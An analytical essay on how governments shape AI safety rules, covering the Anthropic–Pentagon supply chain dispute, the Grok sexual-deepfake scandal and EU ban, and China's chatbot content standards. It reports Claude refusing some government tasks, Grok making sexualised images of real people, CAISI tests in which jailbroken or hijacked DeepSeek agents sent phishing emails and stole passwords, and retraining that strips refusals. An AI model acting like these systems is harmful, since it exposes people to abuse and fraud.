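The D.C. Circuit had been more sympathetic to the government from the start. On 8 April it refused to suspend the designation while it heard the case. It weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage the Pentagon's supply of AI during a war (Washington Examiner, *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon's 'supply chain risk' designation*). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the September majority opinion (192 F.4th 537), joined by Judge Neomi Rao. They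 found "ample support" for the Pentagon's conclusion (Stanciuc 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*).

Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a law firm's analysis, sets out the majority's reasoning. The majority reasoned that Anthropic can influence what the model does because it trains the model and could in theory send updates. It held that the newer law requires no malice, because it covers anyone who may "otherwise manipulate" a product. It found that urgency excused the lack of advance notice, because war with Iran began within days of the dispute. It also cited times when Claude had refused government tasks, although Anthropic later resolved those refusals.

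The wording gives the majority a reasonable argument. Only one item on the list contains the word "maliciously", and a company can extract data without malice. But "otherwise" suggests that Congress meant manipulation similar to sabotage, the first item on the list. The majority's reading is also very broad. If the ability to change a product is enough to make a company a potential risk, every company that trains a model for the Pentagon is one, and the secretary can choose which to exclude.

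The courts disagreed about free speech, and different wording can't explain why. Lin found that Anthropic's public statements were a substantial reason for the punishment. The majority saw "no causal connection", because it thought Hegseth was reacting to the failure of the negotiations. Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years without any penalty, which supports the majority. But Michael's memo lists the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the things that raised the risk, so it is hard to see how there was no connection at all. It is less clear whether Hegseth would have done the same to a company that refused quietly.

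Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* says she argued that Anthropic did meet the law's definition of a supply chain risk. This is probably a slip for "did not", since the government argued that Anthropic met the definition, and she had sharply criticised Hegseth's decision at the May hearing.

Because the government needed only one valid designation, its defeat in California has not reopened the Pentagon's supply chain to Anthropic. Contractors may have to report where they use Anthropic's products in government work and stop if the Pentagon tells them to. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026).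 The government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no legal question of broad significance (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026).

The full court had not announced a decision by 20 November. Courts rarely grant such requests, but Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks this one will probably succeed because the full court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The dissent and the conflict with Lin's ruling also help Anthropic.

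### Whether a commander can rely on Claude

The best argument for the Pentagon is that soldiers need to know in advance what their equipment will do. A rifle maker has no say in where an army points its rifles. Michael said that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders told him the Pentagon would have to phone the company in real time to ask for an exception to one of the company's red lines. If that is what they proposed, no commander could accept it during a missile attack. Michael also said that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a particular operation. Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to that use, but an officer planning the next operation might still wonder whether Anthropic would object.

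Training makes the worry more serious. The hard constraints in Anthropic's constitution may not fully apply to a specialised product like Claude Gov, but the Pentagon cannot find out what a developer taught a model by reading its weights. "This is a fundamental black box," Rao said at the May hearing, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Katsas worried that the model would remain unpredictable.

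Another argument, based on democracy, is that voters can remove a president who misuses surveillance but not a company's chief executive. Amodei accepted part of this argument when he wrote that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions.

The argument about black boxes is weak because it applies equally to Anthropic's rivals. The government conceded before Lin that Claude is no riskier than any other model of its kind, so the only remaining difference was how much the Pentagon trusted Anthropic. The Pentagon does have some reason to trust Anthropic less, because a supplier that considers certain lawful uses wrong has a motive to interfere with them. But Anthropic announced its limits, which makes them easier to plan around than undisclosed limits. It also offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

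The Pentagon's reliability argument is therefore a good reason not to buy Claude, but a much weaker reason to stop contractors from using it. The government argues that Claude could otherwise return to military systems through a subcontractor. Lin replied that ordinary procurement rules already appear to prevent that.

The government has also acted as if it were less afraid than its arguments suggest. Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) cites CNBC reporting that the military used Anthropic's models to support operations in the Iran war after the talks had collapsed. On 20 November Michael told CNBC that the Pentagon no longer uses Claude for "war activities". He complained that Anthropic's terms forbid battlefield management and weapons development. These restrictions go well beyond the two bans in Lin's account of the negotiations, but Michael may have been describing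 the company's ordinary commercial terms.

### What the punishment teaches other developers

Anthropic's strongest argument is that if a government can punish a developer for keeping a safeguard, other developers have a reason not to have any. Lin accepted a version of this when she wrote that a public example works by deterring others, in this case presumably other AI companies and defence contractors.

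In the two-developer game from the previous section, a small penalty would be enough to make both developers drop the rule. In the version where trust is enough, a developer whose rival keeps the rule gets 3 for keeping it too and 2 for dropping it. If a government penalizes keeping the rule by more than 1, each developer does better by dropping it, whatever the other does.

Anthropic estimated that the real penalty would be the loss of between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and other Pentagon-related customers, and of several billion dollars of its total revenue in 2026. More than a hundred business customers contacted it in alarm. One partner with a multi-million-dollar contract switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, which is unrelated to defence. Lin's provisional order limited the damage from late March onwards, and Anthropic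 went on to raise $81.3 billion when it listed on the Nasdaq exchange on 19 November, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. A company of that size can afford to keep its rule, but a small developer that depended on military contracts probably could not.

So far, the evidence that other companies have drawn this lesson is mostly testimony. Trade associations told Lin that their members feared similar treatment, and 38 employees of major AI companies told her that the government's actions would discourage professional debate about catastrophic misuse. These people had reasons to support Anthropic, and they described fears rather than the actual removal of a safeguard. But the D.C. Circuit's ruling makes the fear more reasonable. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer asks whether a logistics company that refuses to send staff into a war zone without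 protection would now be a supply chain risk too.

The same incentive could also push developers to move their limits from the contract into the model. The Pentagon can see a contract clause and demand its removal before signing, but a trained refusal is harder to find and negotiate away. Hidden limits would be worse for commanders than the clause Hegseth rejected and would give the government much stronger grounds for distrust.

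### Buying from someone else

The Pentagon could avoid Anthropic's rule by buying a model from a company that did not insist on it. Within hours of the break with Anthropic, OpenAI announced a deal to supply the Pentagon. OpenAI and the Pentagon had reportedly agreed on a "safety layer", which Amodei called "safety theater" in an internal memo that *The Information* published. He had just lost the business to OpenAI, so his opinion is not neutral. But if the safety layer is software that can block requests, and it covers the same uses, it may limit the Pentagon more effectively than a clause that Anthropic could not enforce.

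Hegseth's January order requires companies that sign new AI contracts with the Pentagon to accept "any lawful use", which makes it hard for Anthropic's rivals to put stricter limits in their terms. They would have to build any limit beyond the law into the model or the software around it. If such a limit blocked something lawful during an operation, the Pentagon would have the same complaint it had about Anthropic, with better evidence. Rivals therefore have little room to keep a rule the department dislikes, whether or not they share Anthropic's view of surveillance and weapons.

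But a customer can only buy elsewhere if someone else sells what it needs. In April Anthropic introduced Mythos, a model especially good at finding weaknesses in software. Soon afterwards the National Security Agency and NASA reportedly began using it, even though the government was defending the designation in court. Michael called Mythos "a separate national security moment" because of this ability. The government has a reason to tolerate Anthropic's terms, or to force their removal with something like the Defense Production Act, only as long as no rival can match Anthropic's model.

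Anthropic's two bans apply to people who use Claude under Anthropic's terms. An official who switches to another company's model is limited only by that company's product and contract, and by the law. Anthropic kept its bans through nine months of pressure, but it could not extend them to other companies' models. The bans would bind the Pentagon whichever model it buys only if Congress wrote them into law or the Pentagon adopted them itself.

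## Grok's image tool and the European Union's ban

The Pentagon wanted one developer to drop a rule, but in January 2026 governments on three continents wanted another, Elon Musk's company xAI, to add one. xAI's chatbot, Grok, had been turning photographs of real people into sexual images on X, the social network that Musk also owns. The European Union (EU) has since passed a law that makes one embedded safety rule compulsory for image generators on its market.

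### What Grok produced

xAI released Grok's "edit image" feature in the second half of December 2025, as NDTV Profit's *'No Place In Europe'* reports. A user could tag Grok on X, type a few words and get back an altered version of someone else's photograph. OpenAI and Google forbid sexual images of real people who have not consented, and their image tools usually refuse to make them, though users sometimes find ways around the refusals. Grok often complied. xAI was also offering a "spicy mode" for explicit pictures.

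According to The Decoder's *European Commission opens new investigation into X over Grok*, the surge began on 31 December, after Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. Users then asked Grok to undress women and children in real photographs. Vergnolle (2026) adds in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* that Grok depicted children in sexualised poses and sometimes showed them being physically harmed.

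The New York Times estimated that Grok published at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated about 3 million sexualised images of men, women and children in eleven days. The group took a random sample of 20,000 images, found that about 65 percent were sexualised, and applied that share to the roughly 4.6 million images Grok made in that period.

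The same method gives about 23,000 images of children, or 0.5 percent of 4.6 million. That estimate rests on about 100 pictures in the sample, so sampling error alone could put the true number anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000. Vergnolle's "at least 23,000" is therefore too firm. She also describes all of them as child sexual abuse material, which is a legal category, whereas CCDH counted a picture as sexualised if it showed someone in swimwear or underwear. A count of finished images also can't show how many of the people in them were real or had consented.

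On 8 January, X limited the feature to paying subscribers. On 14 January it announced that Grok would no longer let any user edit photographs of real people to put them in revealing clothes such as bikinis. It also stopped Grok from generating new images of real people in such clothes, but only in countries where those images are illegal. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, thought these fixes insufficient. El Español's *Bruselas lanza otro expediente sancionador contra X por las imágenes sexualizadas* (2026) quotes a spokesperson who said that X had to eliminate the images completely, not just limit them.

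xAI had little commercial reason to add the rule sooner, because the people in the photographs suffered the harm and the people typing the prompts were its users. X changed the tool within about two weeks of the surge, once it faced public anger and the threat of penalties.

### What each government could do

Britain, Malaysia and Indonesia were among the first to act, according to Nairametrics' *EU launches new investigation into X over sexual deepfakes* (2026). No government could install a rule in Grok itself, so each used its own laws to put pressure on X or xAI.

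| Government | Response in January 2026 | What it could compel |
|---|---|---|
| Indonesia and Malaysia | Temporarily blocked Grok | Loss of access to the country until xAI promised changes |
| Britain | Ofcom, the communications regulator, opened an investigation of X | A fine of up to 10 percent of worldwide revenue, or a court order to cut off the service in Britain |
| France | Paris prosecutors widened an existing inquiry into X | Criminal penalties under French law |
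| California | The attorney general opened an investigation and demanded that xAI stop | A lawsuit under state law |
| European Commission | Opened an investigation of X | A fine of up to 6 percent of worldwide turnover, and orders to change the service in the EU |

A block takes effect within days, but it applies only in the country that imposes it, and it removes the whole chatbot, including its harmless uses. A fine leaves the product available and can take years. X announced its main changes within days of the two blocks and the opening of the British investigation, so it is hard to tell which pressure mattered most.

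The Commission acted under the Digital Services Act, which sets duties for online platforms. The largest platforms must assess the risks of a major new feature before they launch it, send the Commission their assessment, and reduce the risks they find. The Commission classified X as one of these platforms in 2023 because it had 112 million monthly users in the EU. The investigation therefore concerns how carefully X introduced Grok to its platform, not whether Grok contains a particular rule.

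The Commission had already fined X €120 million in December 2025 for misleading "verified" badges, poor advertising records and obstacles to researchers. The White House attacked that fine as an assault on free speech, and President Trump restricted travel for Thierry Breton, a former commissioner who had promoted the Act, according to El Español. An EU order to an American developer can therefore strain relations with Washington in a way that an order to a European developer does not. In December 2026 Vergnolle still treated the Grok investigation as a test that the EU had yet to pass, and asked whether Europe needed new AI rules or only needed to enforce its existing ones.

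### From the scandal to a new law

Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, initially thought existing law was largely sufficient, according to Agence Europe's *Explicit ban on AI models that generate sexual deepfakes*. That was a reasonable view of X, which is an online platform. But Tech Policy Press' *EU moves to regulate AI nudification but key challenges remain* explains that the Digital Services Act covers online platforms and search engines, so it does not reach a separate website or app that undresses people in photographs.

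Members of the European Parliament wanted to deal with the technology itself. They could do so through the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. The Commission had proposed the package in November 2025 to simplify the Act, without a ban on sexual deepfakes. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, and Parliament each added one in March 2026, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Parliament's committees approved their version by 101 votes to 9, Eunews reported. The package took effect on 27 July, according to Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), and the ban itself on 2 December.

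EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, complains in its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) that lawmakers rushed the ban and bypassed the AI Act's own procedure for reviewing its list of prohibited practices. The criticism of the procedure is fair, but the final wording is more careful than either the Council's or Parliament's first version.

### What the ban prohibits

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) adds two entries to that list. One forbids anyone to supply or use AI that makes or alters "realistic images, videos, audio or similar material" showing an identifiable person's intimate parts, or showing that person in sexually explicit activity, without "freely-given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit consent". The other covers child sexual abuse material and has no exception for consent, but it does have exceptions for police work and for testers who try to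 make a system produce such material to check its safeguards.

On their own, these words would outlaw almost any capable image generator, because a determined user could probably make most of them produce a forbidden picture. Another paragraph narrows the ban so that a provider, the Act's term for a company that puts a system on the market, breaks it in only two cases. Either the system's purpose is to make the forbidden material, or the material is "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the system lacks "reasonable and adequate technical safety measures and other safeguards to reliably prevent" it and to correct misuse.

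| System | Does the ban apply to its provider? |
|---|---|
| App meant for undressing people without their consent | Yes, whatever other safeguards it has |
| General image generator that easily makes such pictures and has weak safeguards | Yes |
| The same generator with adequate safeguards | No |
| Virtual fitting room or medical app that shows nudity with the person's consent | No |

So a general-purpose image generator with effective safeguards falls outside the ban. In effect, the law requires one embedded safety rule in any generator that could easily make these images, which is that it must reliably refuse to make them or block them.

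The provider can choose where in the system to put the rule. Lawmakers suggested cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering prompts and outputs, restricting uses and detecting abuse. A clause in a usage policy, like the two prohibitions in Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon, would probably not be enough by itself, because the ban calls for technical measures.

The law's recitals, the introductory paragraphs that explain its purpose, set a milder standard than the words "reliably prevent" suggest. Under the recital on the ban, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and either prevent the images or sufficiently reduce their likelihood. Recitals are not binding on their own, but *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* points out that courts read the articles in light of them. A perfect standard would be impossible to meet because training a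 model to refuse makes refusal likely, not certain. If safeguards had stopped 99.9 percent of the 3 million sexualised images Grok produced in eleven days, 3,000 would still have got through. Regulators and courts would have to decide whether that was sufficient, and the standard should rise as the best available safeguards improve.

The ban also does not cover every kind of image involved in the scandal that prompted it. It applies to realistic pictures that show intimate parts or explicit activity, and the recitals exclude partly nude pictures that show neither. The best-known Grok images included a fake picture of Ebba Busch, Sweden's deputy prime minister, in a bikini, according to UA.News' *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect*. A generator that puts any woman in a bikini on request, but produces nothing more explicit, could be legal under the ban. X's promise of 14 January was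 stricter on this point, but X can withdraw it at any time.

Developers of open-weight models worried about being liable when other people misuse or break their systems. AlgorithmWatch, a research and advocacy group, argued in *Perspectives on Article 5 AI Omnibus* (2026) that providers who take suitable precautions should not be. The final text mostly adopts this position. A provider has to anticipate simple tricks, such as a reworded prompt, but not a user who makes a "significant technical modification". Retraining the weights presumably counts as one, but it is much less clear whether deleting a filter by changing one line of code does.

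### Who enforces it

The AI Office, part of the Commission, supervises any system whose provider also developed the underlying model, with a few exceptions, and any system built into a very large platform. Grok on X fits both descriptions. National regulators supervise most other systems, including small apps that run on another provider's model. The AI Office can inspect a company's premises in the EU, order it to give access to its systems, and, if it disobeys, fine it up to 5 percent of its average daily turnover for each day of delay.

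The maximum fine for breaking the ban is €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Tech Policy Press' *EU lawmakers move to ban AI nudifiers but enforcement remains unclear*. For small and medium-sized companies, the AI Act caps the fine at the lower of the two amounts. An undressing app with a turnover of €1 million a year therefore risks a fine of at most €70,000, which its owner might treat as a cost of doing business. Regulators can also order such an app off the market, which is a more serious threat if the owner is within their reach.

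When the ban began, fifteen months after the deadline for appointing the authorities that the Act requires, Austria, Belgium and Croatia still had not done so, and eleven other countries had made only temporary appointments, according to a Politico report that UA.News relays. Agora Digitale Transformation, a German think tank, found that nine of the ten most popular undressing websites in the EU were still accessible on the first day. Most of these sites had therefore not shut down in anticipation of the ban, though a first-day count shows little about what regulators could achieve in a year.

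The Commission first targeted companies that help people find the apps. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports that on 2 December the Commission asked Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta how they prevent undressing apps from spreading on their services. These were requests for information under the Digital Services Act, not penalties. The Commission also published draft guidelines on the ban and will accept comments until 8 January 2027, so providers have to obey the ban before the guidance is final.

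### Powers over general-purpose models

The image ban covers one kind of output, but the AI Act also has broader rules for general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task and be built into many products. Developers must document how they trained these models and have a policy for respecting copyright. Developers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce "systemic risks", meaning harms on a scale that could affect the EU as a whole. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations.

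These duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Since then it has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model, order a developer to reduce a risk, and restrict the model or withdraw it from the EU market. It can also fine the developer up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

These rules give the Commission far more power over a frontier developer than the image ban does, but they do not specify what a model must refuse. The developer identifies the risks and chooses the safeguards, and the Commission judges whether the developer has done enough. Two developers could therefore both comply even if their models refuse different things.

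A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, fills in some of the detail. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and signing it gives developers a simpler way to show they comply with the Act. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed all of it. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. It complained that other parts of the Act and the Code would harm innovation, and it objected particularly to the copyright rules. Meta refused to sign. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. The Commission's first list of signatories, in August 2025, included no Chinese developer.

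Meta refused to sign, but the Act still applies to it, and it has to demonstrate compliance in some other way. Signing did not prevent the Grok scandal, which came about five months after xAI accepted the safety chapter. The four risks that the chapter requires every signatory to assess are weapons of mass destruction, loss of control over AI, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. A general duty to manage the worst risks is probably a poor substitute for a specific rule when the harm is smaller and more common.

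### Does the European rule spread?

The AI Act applies to a provider anywhere in the world that puts a system on the EU market. Collecting a fine is harder when the provider has no office or bank account in Europe, and Entrevue's *Sexual Deepfakes* (2026) names platforms hosted outside the EU as a major challenge for regulators. Bruna Martins dos Santos of the human rights organisation Witness wants regulators to supervise the whole chain, including app stores, platforms and payment services. This could work well against apps that need paying customers, but it would not stop someone from running a modified copy of an AI system on their own computer. The Act's definition of a deployer also excludes people who use AI for purely personal purposes, although they may still be committing a crime.

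A provider can stay in Europe and comply with the ban by blocking the forbidden function only there. People in Europe can often evade the block by connecting through a server in another country. The block also does not protect Europeans from users elsewhere, because someone in a country with no such rule could still upload a European's photograph and post the result.

Anu Bradford, the law professor who coined the term "Brussels effect", argues that EU rules spread without a treaty when five conditions hold. The EU market must be too valuable for companies to leave, its regulators capable, and its rules strict. The rules must also protect people who can't easily move elsewhere, such as consumers, and making a separate version for Europe must be impractical or too expensive.

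Apple's response to two EU rules shows why the last condition matters. Apple changed the charging port on iPhones everywhere after the EU required phones to have a common one. But when the EU required it to allow rival app stores, Apple wrote software that allows them in the EU and kept its old rule in most other countries. A safety filter is also software, so a company could likewise apply it only in the EU.

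X applied its rule against editing real people into revealing clothes to everyone, but applied its rule against generating new pictures of real people in such clothes only where the law required it. The worldwide rule came almost eleven months before the ban took effect, so public anger and pressure from several governments explain it better than the EU market alone. Neither Bradford's argument nor the ban gives X a reason to keep the worldwide rule outside Europe.

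The effect should be stronger for rules built into a model's weights. If a developer removes sexual pictures from its training data, the change affects every copy of the model, and training a second model for the rest of the world would be expensive. Philipp Hacker, a law professor whom Entrevue quotes, expects the ban at least to make large companies think harder about protective measures. Some may find it simpler to offer one model trained without such pictures than to apply different restrictions by country. But the ban lets providers choose their method, and a company that earns money from explicit images outside Europe has a strong incentive to keep its training data unchanged and use a filter only in Europe.

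## China's content rules at home and abroad

China requires many embedded safety rules in chatbots, while the European Union requires one in image generators. A company that offers a chatbot to the Chinese public has to keep it from producing 31 kinds of content, several of them political, and test it against banks of questions. But Chinese developers publish the weights of many of their models, so people outside China can remove the rules from their own copies.

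### What a chatbot in China must avoid

Seven Chinese central government departments jointly issued the basic law, the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, which took effect on 15 August 2023. Article 4 requires AI services to uphold the "Core Socialist Values", an official list of civic virtues that the Communist Party promotes. It bans content that encourages people to overthrow the socialist system, harms the nation's image, supports separatism, or spreads ethnic hatred, violence, obscenity or false information. It also covers discrimination, privacy, intellectual property, and physical and mental health, so it mixes political rules with ones common elsewhere.

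The company offering the service is responsible for what the chatbot writes. If it discovers illegal content, it has to stop it, correct the model, for example by retraining, and report the problem. Services that could shape public opinion or mobilise people, including general chatbots, also need a security assessment and have to file details of their algorithms with the regulator. In practice, companies do both before they launch. Regulators can order corrections and suspend a service if its owner refuses to make them. They can also use "technical measures" against foreign services that break the rules, which in practice means blocking them.

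The Measures apply only to services for the public in mainland China. A company or university that develops a model without offering it to the public there is exempt.

### Testing with banks of questions

A technical standard sets pass marks for these principles. The version in force is GB/T 45654-2025, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), which took effect on 1 November 2025 and builds on a technical document from February 2024. A research institute of the Ministry of Public Security helped draft it, as did Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, MiniMax and DeepSeek, whose own models are tested against it.

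Eight of the standard's 31 risks are violations of socialist values and nine are kinds of discrimination. The others are commercial violations, harms to individuals, and inaccurate or useless answers in sensitive services such as medicine. The developer builds three banks of questions, updates them at least monthly, and tests the model on a random sample from each:

| Question bank | Minimum size | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
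|---|---|---|---|
| Questions covering all 31 risks | 2,000 | 1,000 checked by people and 1,000 by software | At least 90% of answers free of every risk |
| Questions the model must refuse | 500 | 300 | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model must not refuse | 500 | 300 | Refuses at most 5% |

A model can therefore pass with 100 bad answers in a sample of 1,000. The 90 percent mark is in the main text, but the two refusal rates are in an appendix marked "for reference". On refusals, the main text requires only that a model refuse questions that are obviously extreme or obviously try to elicit illegal content, and answer all others. The "T" in the standard's number means that it is recommended, not compulsory, but companies still have a strong reason to follow it because regulators can use it when they review filings. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology,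 which published an English translation, thinks it is unclear how far anyone can enforce the stricter parts while Chinese developers compete so fiercely.

The bank of questions that a model must not refuse covers China's political system, beliefs, history and "heroic martyrs", among other subjects. A chatbot that declined to discuss Chinese history would fail. Its answers must also avoid the 31 risks, so developers have a reason to teach the model acceptable answers as well as refusals.

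The 90 percent mark applies to the model's own output before any filtering, so a developer can't pass by adding a filter to an unrestricted model. The developer has to train the rules into the weights, and the rules then reach users abroad when it publishes the model.

The standard also requires safeguards in the surrounding software, such as keyword filters and the suspension of users who repeatedly enter illegal material. If the model runs on a user's own device, the provider must install a filter there and update it whenever the device goes online. These duties apply only to the service provider.

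### Companion chatbots

On 10 April 2026 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, and four other agencies issued separate rules for chatbots that act like people. The rules, which took effect on 15 July, cover AI that imitates human personality "to provide sustained emotional interaction" and exempt customer service, workplace and research tools that don't do this (Chen, 2026, *Are we human?*).

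Just Security's *China’s First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line* describes rules that bar providers from designing a service to make users of any age emotionally dependent on it. Providers must remind users to take a break after two hours of continuous use, and they can't offer minors a virtual partner or relative. They must file a safety assessment when they launch a service and again when it reaches a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. App stores must check for the filing before listing an app.

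A two-hour reminder is easy to build into a chatbot, but a rule against causing dependence is much harder to follow because the same conversation might comfort one lonely person and isolate another. The largest companies removed custom characters instead. Tencent's Yuanbao shut down its characters on 30 June. Alibaba's Qwen announced that it would disable user-created characters on 10 July and its remaining agents on 15 July, and ByteDance's Doubao also chose 15 July. Doubao had about 345 million monthly users in March and Qwen about 166 million, though only some of them used the characters. Some users had modelled a character on a dead relative or partner.

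Doubao's notice to users gave only "product function adjustments" as the reason, but Yicai's *ByteDance, Alibaba Rile Users With End to Human-Like AI Agent Features* reports that both companies cited uncertainty about the rules. Liu Dingding, an industry observer interviewed for the state-run Global Times (Ma and Zhang, 2026, *Chinese LLMs Doubao, Qwen to shut down personalized AI agents*), thought the companies also wanted to spend less on a business with limited commercial prospects. That may be true, but it doesn't explain why three rivals made the same decision within about two weeks of the deadline.

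The effect was uneven even inside China. ByteDance directed Doubao's users to its own companion app, Maoxiang. Under Maoxiang's privacy policy, turning on the restricted mode for minors was still mostly up to users or their guardians. Smaller companion apps kept running. If users move to them, the regulator will have to find and inspect many small services instead of a few large ones.

China also did not try to apply these rules abroad. The December 2025 draft excluded products aimed at overseas users, according to Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?*, and the final rules cover services offered to the public in China.

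### R1 1776

In January 2025 DeepSeek published the weights of R1, a model that reasons step by step before it answers. R1 avoided political subjects that are sensitive in China, which also affected users in other countries. Neowin's *Perplexity releases open-source R1 1776 reasoning model without China censorship* gives the example of an investor who asks what a Chinese invasion of Taiwan would do to Nvidia's share price.

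A month later Perplexity, an American AI search company, released R1 1776, a version of R1 retrained so that it no longer followed the Chinese content rules. It was named after the year of the American Declaration of Independence. Perplexity also published the new weights. The *R1 1776* page on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, shows about 57,000 downloads in one month and 11 further versions that other people trained from it.

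Perplexity tested R1 1776 on more than 1,000 sensitive questions in several languages. Human annotators and AI models judged how likely it was to dodge a question or sanitise the answer. Perplexity ran this test itself, and it measured only evasion, so it is not enough to support the company's claim that the model is "unbiased, accurate, and factual". In its own tests, Perplexity also found that R1 1776 did as well as the original R1 on mathematics and reasoning, but it reported no test of whether the model still refused dangerous requests as often. Removing one set of rules could weaken others by accident, and users would need that test to find out.

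Beijing could do very little about R1 1776. It could forbid DeepSeek, a Chinese company, to publish weights in future, but it can't recall copies people have already downloaded. Its rules for AI services also don't cover what Perplexity offers to Americans. Any government would have the same problem with published weights, whatever the content of its rules.

Removing a model's refusals may not remove every effect of the content rules. China Media Project, a research group, tested R1 in DeepSeek's own app, on Hugging Face's servers and on its own computers, where it used versions that others had labelled "uncensored". In all three places it found signs of official "guidance", meaning answers that steer the reader toward preferred facts. The versions on its own computers were smaller than the full R1, so the comparison isn't exact, but the result is consistent with developers having trained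 the model to give approved answers as well as to refuse.

### What outside tests found

Researchers have tested Chinese models on rules that most governments want, such as refusing to help criminals, and on China's political rules. The best-known tests come from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, published in September 2025, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones (GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss and Claude Opus 4) on 19 benchmarks.

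When CAISI used a common jailbreak, a way of wording requests to get around trained refusals, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models. CAISI also tested agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks such as sending emails, by giving them malicious instructions meant to divert them from the user's task. Agents built on the same DeepSeek model were 12 times as likely to follow these instructions as agents built on the leading American models. In a simulated environment, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole passwords.

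GPT-5 and Opus 4 may have benefited from filters on their developers' servers, while DeepSeek's published weights come without any, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of training. But the gap is so large that DeepSeek's training probably explains much of it.

China's testing method might also contribute. Under the current standard, assessors test refusals by asking the model questions, but they check protection against malicious inputs mainly by reading the provider's documents and logs. A developer could pass with a model that refuses direct questions but answers them when a user tries a simple trick. CAISI's tests came before that standard took effect, so they are not evidence of how well it works.

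CAISI found that the DeepSeek models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Communist Party narratives as the American ones. According to iHLS, the test had 190 questions about Chinese history and politics, and DeepSeek's answers consistently reflected Party narratives. "Consistently" seems too strong, because TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that one model, V3.1, repeated them in 5 percent of its answers in English and 12 percent in Chinese.

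CAISI is also not a neutral judge. Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, introduced its results as an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI". Its numbers may well be right, but other groups' studies of the same question are a useful check.

CAISI then tested Kimi K2 Thinking, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in November 2025. This test used a larger set of questions, so the scores are not comparable with the earlier ones. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*, the model agreed with about 26 percent of the Party's talking points when the questions were in Chinese, 7 percent in English, and very few in Spanish or Arabic. One possible reason is that the Chinese standard requires question banks in every language a service supports, so a developer whose users write mostly in Chinese has most reason to train its model to follow the rules in that language.

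Other testers found that language made almost no difference. *Controlling information in the age of AI* reports on tests of three Chinese chatbots with more than 100 prompts on about 30 topics. The answers in English, French and Japanese were nearly identical to those in Mandarin. The two studies tested different systems, and CAISI counted agreement with a list of talking points, while these researchers looked at refusals and the general line of the answers. A chatbot that a company runs itself may also have filters that apply in every language.

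CEIAS, a Central European institute that studies Asia, asked Chinese models about politics, human rights and minorities in other countries. On sensitive topics, about a third of Kimi's answers and about a quarter of DeepSeek's switched to official Chinese messages. Some answers never mentioned the country in the question. It made no difference whether the country was friendly to China or how it was governed. Chinese officials probably did not want this, since a question about another country's minorities does not threaten China's political system. The models had learned to associate sensitive topics with official messages, and they gave those messages far more widely than China's rules required.

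### Whose idea of safety

Perplexity described its retraining as the removal of censorship. Under the Chinese standard, the same retraining would probably make a passing model fail, because the standard lists separatism and harm to the national image as safety risks alongside terrorism. The Chinese word *anquan* can mean either "safety" or "security". The standard's own English title uses "security", but its American translators mostly chose "safety". Officials from the two countries could agree that AI must be safe while having very different rules in mind.

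The lists overlap. China's includes the unauthorised use of a person's likeness, which would cover many of the pictures that led to the European ban. But its 31 risks do not explicitly include chemical or biological weapons or cyberattacks, which are among Anthropic's hard constraints, although a catch-all item for illegal content might cover some of them. A rule both countries accepted would have to come from the overlap, and even there they might disagree about what counts as extremism.

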